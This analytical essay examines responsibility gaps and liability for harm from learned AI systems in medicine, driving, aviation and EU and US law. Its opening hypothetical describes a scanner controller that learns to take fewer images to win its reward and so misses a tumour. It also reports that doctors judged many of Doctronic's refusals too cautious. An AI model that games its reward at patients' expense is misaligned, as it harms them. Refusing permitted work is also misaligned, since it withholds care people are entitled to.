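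In the case of continuing learning, a controller decides how many images the scanner takes of each patient. It is rewarded for sharp images and short scans. After several months at the hospital, it has learned to take fewer images of patients who breathe heavily, because many of those images would be blurred. A small tumour lies between two of the images. No test before release could have revealed this behaviour, because the controller had not yet learned it.

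The second premise seems to fit the controller better, since nobody could have inspected behaviour that did not yet exist. But its maker made more choices that someone could question. The maker let the controller keep learning, chose a reward that did not count missing images, and could have set a minimum number of images per patient. A habit is easier to notice than a single mistake. If the controller had reduced the average from 300 images to 200 over ten weeks, a simple weekly count would have shown the change, so the maker or the hospital is at fault if neither was watching.

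If the maker did set a sensible minimum and check the counts every week, but the controller harmed the patient on the second day of its new behavior, nobody may deserve blame, just as nobody may for the frozen model's miss. Continued learning shifts much of the maker's duty from testing to setting limits and monitoring, but it does not remove that duty. Both cases can leave a responsibility gap, but a much narrower one than Matthias suggests.

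Johannes Himmelreich, who denies that responsibility gaps arise, defines them more strictly. As Königs reports his definition, a gap exists only if nobody is responsible for what the machine did but a person who did the same thing would have been. By this test, the frozen model may leave no gap, because a careful doctor can miss a rare tumour without being at fault. The controller might leave one, because a technician who skipped images to save time would deserve blame. Königs objects that the result depends on which person one imagines in the machine's place. A doctor who missed the tumour because she hardly looked at the scan would also be responsible.

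### Gaps that may be harmless or welcome

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the debate rests on a confusion. As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap if responsibility can be traced to a person, and if it cannot, the demand for someone to blame is misplaced. Nobody thinks that an earthquake leaves a responsibility gap. The argument is a good reason not to insist on finding a culprit, but Matthias also wants to avoid blaming people who had no control. He and Tigard disagree mainly about whether it is a problem when no one is to blame. An injured patient has more reason to complain than an earthquake victim, because a company sold the machine and a hospital chose to use it.

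Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can escape blame may take less care. Königs replies that carelessness still deserves blame, so a responsibility gap gives nobody a reason to be careless. He is right in principle, but his reply works only if outsiders can find out who was careless. A company that keeps its tests secret can easily claim to have done everything possible.

Sparrow worries instead that killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them "like vermin". Königs answers that an army can show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments to the dead or, better, by doing all it can to spare civilians. But Sparrow also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, which they would not learn from a monument.

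A bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think society can accept similar gaps in responsibility for AI if the risk is as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide what is feasible, and they may judge their own profession too kindly. Courts, they note, increasingly refuse to let doctors alone decide what counts as good medical practice. The objection is fair, but a regulator could avoid the problem by setting the acceptable risk itself.

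Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which someone has two obligations, cannot meet both, and has no clear reason to put one first. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it must let one of them down. She may feel guilty for years, and others may blame her unfairly. If she passes the choice to a colleague, the colleague suffers instead. A machine would not suffer, but giving it the choice spares the doctor only if people don't then hold her responsible for it. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to machines that people have good reason to trust.

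Danaher considers the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's objection that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had decided it themselves. He replies that delegating can be the right decision even when every possible result is regrettable, as when two sides take a dispute to an arbitrator. Another objection is that companies could hide their own choices behind a machine. Danaher answers that people should discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and suggests social insurance funds to pay for unexpected harm.

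His argument does not apply to the missed tumour, because finding it was plainly the right result. It comes closer when the maker of a diagnostic system weighs missed disease against needless referrals. But there people make the difficult choice themselves when they set the threshold, and the machine only applies it. They should not be excused, because they have the most control.

### Four different gaps

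The argument so far has mostly been about blame, but an injured person may want other things as well. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the present concept is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Not knowing who is responsible is indeed a different problem from the wrong people having control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already divided the concept in another way, according to the kind of responsibility that is missing:

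| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | A doctor cannot tell her patient why the software led her to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that explains its actions to citizens | A government bases decisions on a private company's system that outsiders cannot examine |
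| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers or managers think only about technical benefits |

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. If a fund pays the patient whose scan had too few images, she can afford her treatment, but she still does not know why the scanner missed her tumour. If the fund also pays for the mistakes of careless makers, those makers have less reason to set a minimum number of images.

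An explanation would not necessarily give her someone to blame either. Engineers might take a month to work out which images the controller had left out and why. The hospital could then answer her questions, but the engineers would not have shown that anyone could have known this before the scan. Conversely, a manager may deserve blame for putting a car on the road knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour, even if nobody can ever explain the crash.

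Blaming only the person in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone can also leave an accountability gap. Convicting Uber's test driver did not make the company's managers answer in court for leaving her alone in the car.

The unanswered questions from Congress about SMART, an air traffic planning tool, show that a public accountability gap can exist before anyone gets hurt. This gap would remain even if engineers had written every rule in SMART by hand. The FAA could close it by publishing the tests of SMART.

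Unlike the other gaps, a gap in active responsibility can exist even when somebody clearly has a duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product's side effects are not her concern. If she should have known better, she is to blame for the resulting harm, so a gap in active responsibility can give the victim someone to blame. If makers and hospitals all did their duty, fewer patients would come to harm, but a larger share of the remaining harm would be nobody's fault. Patients would still be better off, as long as someone explained what had happened and paid for their treatment.

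## Fault: when operators, doctors and public authorities are liable

An injured patient usually has to prove negligence to get compensation. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused her harm. Each of these can be harder to prove when the harm involves a learned system.

### The elements of negligence

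Suppose a hospital lets software clear chest X-rays as normal. The software clears 12,400 a year and misses serious disease in 31 of them, about the rate that Storey and colleagues found. The hospital then buys a new scanner and does not test the software on the new scanner's images. The misses double to 62 a year, and one of those patients sues.

A hospital clearly owes its patients a duty of care. It is less clear whether such a duty exists between parties who have had no dealings with each other, such as a pedestrian and the firm that supplied training data for a city's traffic signals.

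American courts sometimes decide whether someone breached a duty by using a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose testing the software would have cost $20,000, and each extra miss costs $100,000. If there was a 10% chance that the new scanner would double the misses, adding 31 in the first year, the expected loss that year was 0.1 × 31 × $100,000 = $310,000, so the hospital should have tested. If the chance was only 0.5%, the expected loss was $15,500, and skipping the test was reasonable. Nobody can calculate that chance from the network's weights, so expert witnesses could easily disagree about it.

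Industry standards may not settle the matter either. Ryan and colleagues find many standards for machine learning but little agreement on what good practice is.

The patient must then prove that the hospital's carelessness more likely than not caused the miss. About 31 of the 62 misses would have happened with the old scanner too, so without better evidence the chance that carelessness caused hers is 50%, which is not quite enough. All 62 patients could lose, although the carelessness harmed about half of them. If the misses had tripled from 31 to 93, the chance would be two in three, and all 93 patients could win. Engineers can rerun a frozen model on her X-ray, but not on the image the old scanner would have taken, because nobody has that image.

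The law may not compensate people for the effects of a proven mistake. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had reduced an English cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured anyway. Some American states let patients claim for a lost chance. Courts rarely compensate people for short delays or worry, so a signal program that delays a thousand people by four minutes each gives none of them a claim.

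### Doctors who follow or reject advice

A court judges a doctor by what a reasonable doctor would have done at the time, not by whether the software was right. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) concludes that under current American law a doctor risks liability mainly when she departs from standard care and the patient suffers harm.

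| What the doctor does | Usual result | Her legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | The patient does well | No claim without harm. If the treatment goes badly anyway, she is safer if it was standard |
| Follows wrong advice | The patient may suffer harm | Liable if a reasonable doctor would have noticed the mistake |
| Rejects correct advice | The patient may suffer harm | Liable if her own decision fell below the standard of care, and the software's warning is evidence against her |
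| Rejects wrong advice | The patient does well | No claim, and probably no credit either |

This gives doctors a reason to use software only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If the software correctly recommends an unusual dose, a doctor who gives the standard dose is fairly safe from a lawsuit, even though her patient does worse.

The standard of care can change, however. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A hospital that refuses to use well-tested software could one day lose a case for the same reason.

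Jurors may not apply the law as lawyers expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the software had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice. People therefore seem more willing to excuse a doctor for following unusual advice than Price and colleagues' account of the law implies.

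In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether mock jurors judge a radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with software. The radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% of jurors sided with the patient if the software had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the software had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Telling jurors how often the software made mistakes tended to make them more lenient toward the radiologist.

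These participants read short descriptions, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial, and most real claims settle before trial. Even so, a radiologist who expects such verdicts has a reason to order another scan even when she is almost sure that an alert is false, because a missed cancer is more likely than a needless scan to lead to a lawsuit.

Courts have decided very few cases that would settle these questions. For a 2024 article, Mello and Guha reviewed more than 800 decisions about software. Only about fifty concerned physical injuries, and most of those involved conventional software.

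### When the maker takes the doctor's place

Doctors who use IDx-DR, an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, don't check its results and often couldn't, because they are not eye specialists. Its maker therefore carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for its diagnoses. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), co-written by the company's founder, Abràmoff, argues that makers of such systems should do the same whenever clinics use them properly and for their approved purpose.

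The system's trial excluded patients with persistent vision loss, so a clinic that tests such a patient may itself be liable for the result. It is unclear what the maker owes a patient who gets a wrong result. If courts treat the maker like a doctor, missing the disease would not by itself prove negligence. The patient would have to show that a reasonable doctor would have found the disease in the same photographs, or that the maker was careless in designing or testing the system.

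### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further by letting software approve treatment. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through the company Doctronic for $4 each. Its software uses generative AI to check the patient's identity, the old prescription and a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

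Doctors review the first 250 cases before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, the next 1,000 after it has gone, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, counts the first 250 patients across all medicines. Fortune (2026) reports that the count restarts for each category of medicine, which would be much safer.

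Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. Agreement rises to 97% if approval by either of two doctors is enough. Doctors considered 31% of the software's refusals too cautious, and the company says it can tune the software to approve more.

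Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the software completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made by September, citing data that journalists obtained from the state. Two doctors both disagreed with the software in 13 renewals that reviewers flagged for safety. Doctronic says that no patient has been harmed. Even if so, 600 renewals without harm show only that the rate of harm is probably below one in 200.

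Suppose a woman with heart failure uses software to renew a medicine that can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The software asks whether she has had her blood tests, and she says yes, but she has not seen the results. Her potassium is already too high, and the renewal puts her in hospital.

The patient can sue, because the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact. According to Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, every renewal is issued under the name of a licensed doctor, "whether or not that physician reviews" it, and counts as that doctor's practice of medicine. The named doctor therefore owes the patient a duty of care but may never have heard of her. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor who was only the named prescriber, but the patient can still sue that doctor.

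It would be harder to prove a breach. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that the software cannot refer a case on the basis of a test result it does not see. But a busy doctor might have renewed the prescription without looking at the result either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the software should have access to patients' health records, and compares that access with what prescribers across the country normally see. That comparison is sensible in a negligence case, but it could make a common bad habit the standard for a machine.

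Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the software, and says this holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". But its terms cap the company's liability at the limits of its insurance and require patients to use individual arbitration for most disputes unless they opt out in writing within 30 days.

Accounts of the company's terms conflict. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported in March that the terms disclaimed liability for the system, and the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article reported in August that they denied any doctor–patient relationship. The undated terms on the company's website deny that relationship only for its free chatbot and affirm it for Utah renewals. The company may have changed the terms and can do so again.

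Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who reviewed the software cases with Guha, says courts have not yet had to decide whether the company bears the signing doctor's responsibility (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). The question will soon matter for more patients, because in October Utah approved three more medical pilots that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

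### Hospitals and AI companies

Since 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA) has held that makers of autonomous medical AI are in the best position to manage liability for its failures and must accept it, for example by buying insurance. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the AMA more generally wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from this rule, but the rule is a good one because a maker can retrain a faulty model, while a doctor can only stop using it.

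The rule doesn't always favour doctors and hospitals. In the example of the new scanner, the hospital was best placed to prevent the harm, because the maker may not have known about the scanner.

Makers and hospitals have not agreed on how to apply such a rule. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek's conference in October 2026 that there was a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said that in most states the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He thinks Doctronic's insurance may be a sign that technology companies will accept a share of the liability.

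A maker's promise to pay is worth little to a badly injured patient if the maker is small and uninsured. Insurers could prevent this. Some malpractice insurers have begun to offer special cover for AI, according to Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025). But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that business insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI because they cannot price the risk.

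### The pilot in command

Aviation has a clearer starting point. Under American rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and has the "final authority" over it. International rules make her responsible whether or not she is handling the controls.

Under the rule, the pilot cannot excuse herself by saying that the autopilot was flying. The King Air crew who left Garmin Autoland switched on, for example, were still responsible for the flight. But the rule does not make her liable for every accident. Someone who sues her for negligence still has to show that she flew less carefully than a reasonable pilot would have.

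A pilot can have final authority over an aircraft without being able to exercise it. The Qantas captain's aircraft did not respond to the stick, and the Lion Air pilots were trying to counteract a program they did not know about. A court should ask what a reasonable pilot could have done with the information and time available, which in these cases depended largely on the manufacturer.

Aviation handles disagreement between people and software better than medicine does, because it has a written rule for the most urgent case. A pilot who follows a collision-avoidance advisory against a controller's instruction has done her duty, even if the advisory turns out to be wrong. Radiologists have no comparable rule for when to follow an alert, so a radiologist learns what standard applied to her only after someone sues her.

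The rule also assumes that each aircraft has a pilot. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, which would shift most of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. This suits such drones because one person may supervise many of them without steering any.

### Suing a road or air authority

A person injured by a badly timed traffic signal may have nobody to sue except the city. States traditionally had immunity from lawsuits, and modern laws have removed it only in part. The US government has accepted liability for its employees' negligence since 1946, but not for "discretionary" functions. To decide whether this exception applies, courts ask whether the employee had a choice and whether that kind of choice involves public policy. The exception does not apply if a rule specified exactly what the employee had to do.

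Air traffic controllers' mistakes usually fall outside the exception. In 1949 an airliner and a fighter aircraft collided while approaching Washington's National Airport, killing all 55 people on the airliner. The courts held the government liable because the controllers were carrying out a task rather than making policy. In December 2025 the government admitted liability for that January's collision over Washington, accepting that an Army helicopter crew and a controller were at fault. By contrast, the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that nobody could sue the FAA for certifying an aircraft after only spot checks, because deciding how thoroughly to inspect was a matter of policy.

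By this reasoning, the FAA's decision to introduce its planning tool SMART and its choice of goals are probably immune. If a manager skipped a mandatory check on one of SMART's recommendations, that would not be a policy decision, so the government could be liable.

Traffic signals run by a learned program are harder to classify. A city makes policy when it decides how to weigh drivers' time against pedestrians', and it carries out a routine task when it repairs a broken detector. But a learned program sets thousands of signal timings a day that no official has considered. The city could argue that each timing applies the policy it approved. A pedestrian who had too little time to cross could reply that nobody at the city chose that timing.

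In New York, a city is immune from liability for a traffic-planning decision if it studied the problem properly and had a reasonable basis for what it decided. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), which established this test, people injured in a collision in Buffalo argued that the pause between one road's green light and the other's was too short. They lost because the city's decision met the test. In *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), the city lost its immunity because it had not properly studied how to stop speeding on a road where a driver hit a 12-year-old cyclist. The jury had assigned 40% of the fault to the city.

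Under this approach, a city that tested a learned program on pedestrian waits and crossing times could keep its immunity, while one that installed the supplier's default settings might lose it. This seems better than the federal test, which can protect a decision that could have involved policy even if nobody considered policy when making it.

Claimants also face practical obstacles. In New York, they generally have 90 days to notify a city of their claim, which leaves little time to find out that a learned program was involved. English courts often reject such claims earlier, by holding that the authority owed no duty. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords decided that a council had no duty to paint a warning on a dangerous road. An authority that creates a danger, for example by showing green to crossing streams of traffic at once, is in a weaker position.

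Utah has protected itself by contract as well. Doctronic must cover claims against the state offices that approved its pilot.

### The liability sink

When claims against makers and authorities are difficult, the injured person tends to sue whoever was nearest. Ryan and colleagues call an operator in that position a "liability sink". The operator may have to pay as well as take the blame.

If a hospital's doctor is negligent, the hospital, as her employer, usually pays the damages, while she may lose her licence or reputation. Under Doctronic's arrangement, by contrast, the named doctor keeps her licence but a patient can still sue her. A doctor in private practice may have to pay damages and also lose her licence or reputation. Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, warns other doctors that they accept terms of service for clinical software without reading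 them.

Courts can hold others liable besides the person most directly involved in an accident. After the Überlingen collision, a bereaved father killed the controller on duty. A Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the air traffic company, including managers, over the practice of leaving one controller alone at night. A German court also held Germany liable to the airline that operated one of the planes, a Tupolev, because the state had never validly handed over control of that airspace to the Swiss company. By contrast, only the test driver was convicted after Uber's fatal crash.

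Ryan and colleagues propose assigning duties before an accident. Engineers write down which person or organisation is responsible for each decision, action or omission, then look for duties that nobody has, that two parties both have, or that nobody has communicated. They also ask what would happen if someone performed a duty late or never. This analysis becomes part of the safety case, the document in which a maker argues that its system is safe enough. After an accident, people who performed their duties can use the analysis in their defence, and a court can use it to see who failed to perform theirs.

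Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a simpler scheme from three Harvard researchers, who would treat AI systems like dogs. Owners would be responsible for them, with stricter rules for the dangerous ones. Somebody would then always be responsible, but a hospital's diagnostic software has both a maker and a user, and the comparison does not show how to divide the duties between them.

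A written list of duties also has limits. If the maker writes it, the maker may leave the hardest duties to the doctor, and an injured patient who never agreed to the list can still sue anyone who owed her care. But the list can show that a duty belongs to nobody while there is still time to assign it. In the heart-failure case, the software asks whether the patient has had a blood test, the named doctor may never see the renewal request, and the pharmacist may assume that someone has read the result. Utah could have required Doctronic to name the person who reads the result before the first renewal.

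## Liability of makers and compensation without fault

An injured person who cannot prove that anyone was careless may still be able to claim compensation from the maker. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so a maker may have to pay even if it was careful. But it is often hard to identify a defect in learned software without considering what the maker could have done differently, which brings back much of the dispute about care.

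### Defects in American law

Most American courts distinguish three kinds of defect, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, restated in 1998:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one car's brake disc.
- A design defect is a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Some states, including Florida, instead consider whether the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.
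- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger.

A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care. Claims about design or warnings are closer to negligence, because a court usually has to consider what a reasonable maker would have done.

Frozen models rarely have manufacturing defects, because every copy is the same. A patient could argue that software departs from its intended design when it misses a tumour, since its maker meant it to find tumours. Accepting that argument would make every error a manufacturing defect, and the maker would in effect insure every patient against a wrong result.

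Most claims will therefore concern design. Suppose a diagnostic model misses 30 cancers in 10,000 patients, and the maker could have released another version that misses only 20, including five that the first version finds. Fifteen of the 30 patients can say that the other version would have found their cancer, but the rest cannot because both versions miss theirs. If the maker had released the better version, five different patients would have suffered harm and would have had trouble arguing that the safer design was defective.

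### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly injured.

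McGee settled with Angulo and her family, who also sued Tesla. Before the trial, the judge dismissed their claim of a manufacturing defect but let the jury consider Autopilot's design and warnings.

Autopilot sounded an alarm when McGee stopped paying attention, and switched off if he ignored the alarm. He could turn it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Autopilot had switched off like this 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the fatal drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought that a longer wait before he could use it again would have prevented the crash. This argument was useful because a jury can follow it without knowing how a neural network recognises a road.

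Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, alone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he admitted that he should not have been distracted. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* quotes Tesla's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at about $70 million. Tesla owed 33% of the combined amount, or $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune (2025)).

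The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This objection is weak, since American courts have long held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (ifeng Tech (2026)). The limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, or $387 million if it counted the full $129 million, in which case the punitive award could stand. In August, the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending. A Florida bill to limit the liability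 of companies that make such systems failed in March, but its supporters can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

### Approval and military orders as a shield

An American maker can sometimes defeat a claim without showing that its product was safe. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court held that the patient could not sue under state law for a defective design, because the FDA had approved the device through its strictest review and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. This is called federal preemption. Patients can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's rules.

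Preemption protects few makers of diagnostic AI. Most of their products reached the market by an easier route, for devices similar to one already on sale, and in 1996 the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device that had taken that route. IDx-DR took a third route, for new kinds of device with moderate risk, and it is less clear how far that route blocks claims.

Military suppliers have a different defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not.

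These conditions are hard to apply to a learned controller in a combat aircraft or an uncrewed submarine. A navy can specify that a vehicle must stay 50 metres from obstacles, but no officer approves each of the network's weights. If the vehicle hits an obstacle, it has not met the specification. If the navy only asked for "safe navigation", the specification was probably not precise enough. The defence fits best when the navy itself chose the limit or reward that led to the harm.

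A supplier also does not have to warn of dangers it has not discovered, which gives it less reason to look for them. American service members generally cannot sue their government for injuries in service, so if the supplier's defence succeeds, military benefits may be their only compensation.

### Software and learning under the European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies first put on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

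A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the injured person doesn't have to propose a better design. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a maker cannot avoid liability just by listing every possible side effect, and should expect some users to lose concentration. A European court could therefore find that the maker of Autopilot should have expected a driver to look for his phone while using it.

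Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or online. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that puts it into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. Drivers therefore cannot claim for delays caused by a badly timed signal.

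Under the 1985 rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after the sale. The directive removes this defence for software the maker still controls, which includes software it can update. The maker is therefore liable for a harmful update and for failing to supply one the product needs to stay safe. It may owe less, or nothing, to an injured owner who carelessly failed to install an update.

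Under the directive, a maker also remains liable for harm from behaviour that a machine learns in service, if the maker designed it to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. The maker's inability to predict the behaviour is no excuse, because it chose to sell a machine that could change. Matthias, by contrast, thought that an elevator manufacturer could not be held responsible for what its elevators learned after delivery.

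If learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats it as a new product from that moment, and the usual ten-year period for claims starts again. That moment could be hard to identify when a controller changes gradually, like the hospital scanner's controller that took slightly fewer images each week.

### Proving a defect nobody can explain

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

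- the maker fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Even after disclosure, technical complexity may make proof excessively difficult, and the recitals give machine learning as an example. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury. She does not have to explain how the system works. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

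These rules help most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. Judges will have to decide what "likely" means. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties".

The maker is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that seems especially suited to neural networks. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the maker's own engineers knew. If the maker can still update the product, this probably includes knowledge that emerges after the sale.

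Whether the development risk defence succeeds may depend on how a court describes the defect. The court could describe it as the misreading of one unusual image, of a kind perhaps nobody had seen before the accident, or as the network's tendency to fail on unusual images, which engineers know about. Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar choice in 1995 over an exploding mineral water bottle. No inspection could find every hairline crack, but the industry knew that bottles could have them, so the court rejected the defence. By the same reasoning, the defence should rarely succeed for the maker of a frozen model.

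Countries can also drop the defence, within limits. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that are keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves it out, so a Finn and a Swede with the same injury from the same kind of car could get different results.

### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People generally can't rely on a directive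 itself in a claim against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to use the old law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive would do little for the patient whose hospital never tested its software with a new scanner, because her complaint is about the hospital's carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims like hers. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

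In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. That is a poor answer for injured people, since fines under the AI Act do not compensate them. But the product directive already makes AI companies liable much as other manufacturers are. The main gaps are claims against careless users, such as hospitals, and harm that occurs while a company is still testing a system. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) mentions recent incidents during testing as a reason for the renewed debate.

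### Paying first and arguing later

Some laws let injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness or a defect. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising these vehicles, makes a company answerable to the regulator for how each one drives, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the car's driving. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

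German law makes a car's keeper, usually its owner, liable for injuries the car causes in operation, except in cases of force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event. The keeper must have insurance, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. Liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is normally limited to €5 million, but the limit is €10 million if automated driving caused the harm. The keeper chose to put a dangerous machine on the road and benefits from it, even though she may have no influence over the software.

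The Montreal Convention of 1999 covers passengers who die or suffer bodily injury in an accident on an international flight. The airline must pay proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or a little over $200,000. It must also pay losses above that limit unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. If a learned flight controller fails unpredictably, an airline that trained its crew and maintained the aircraft properly might avoid paying the excess. A passenger with losses of $1 million would then have to claim about $800,000 from the maker.

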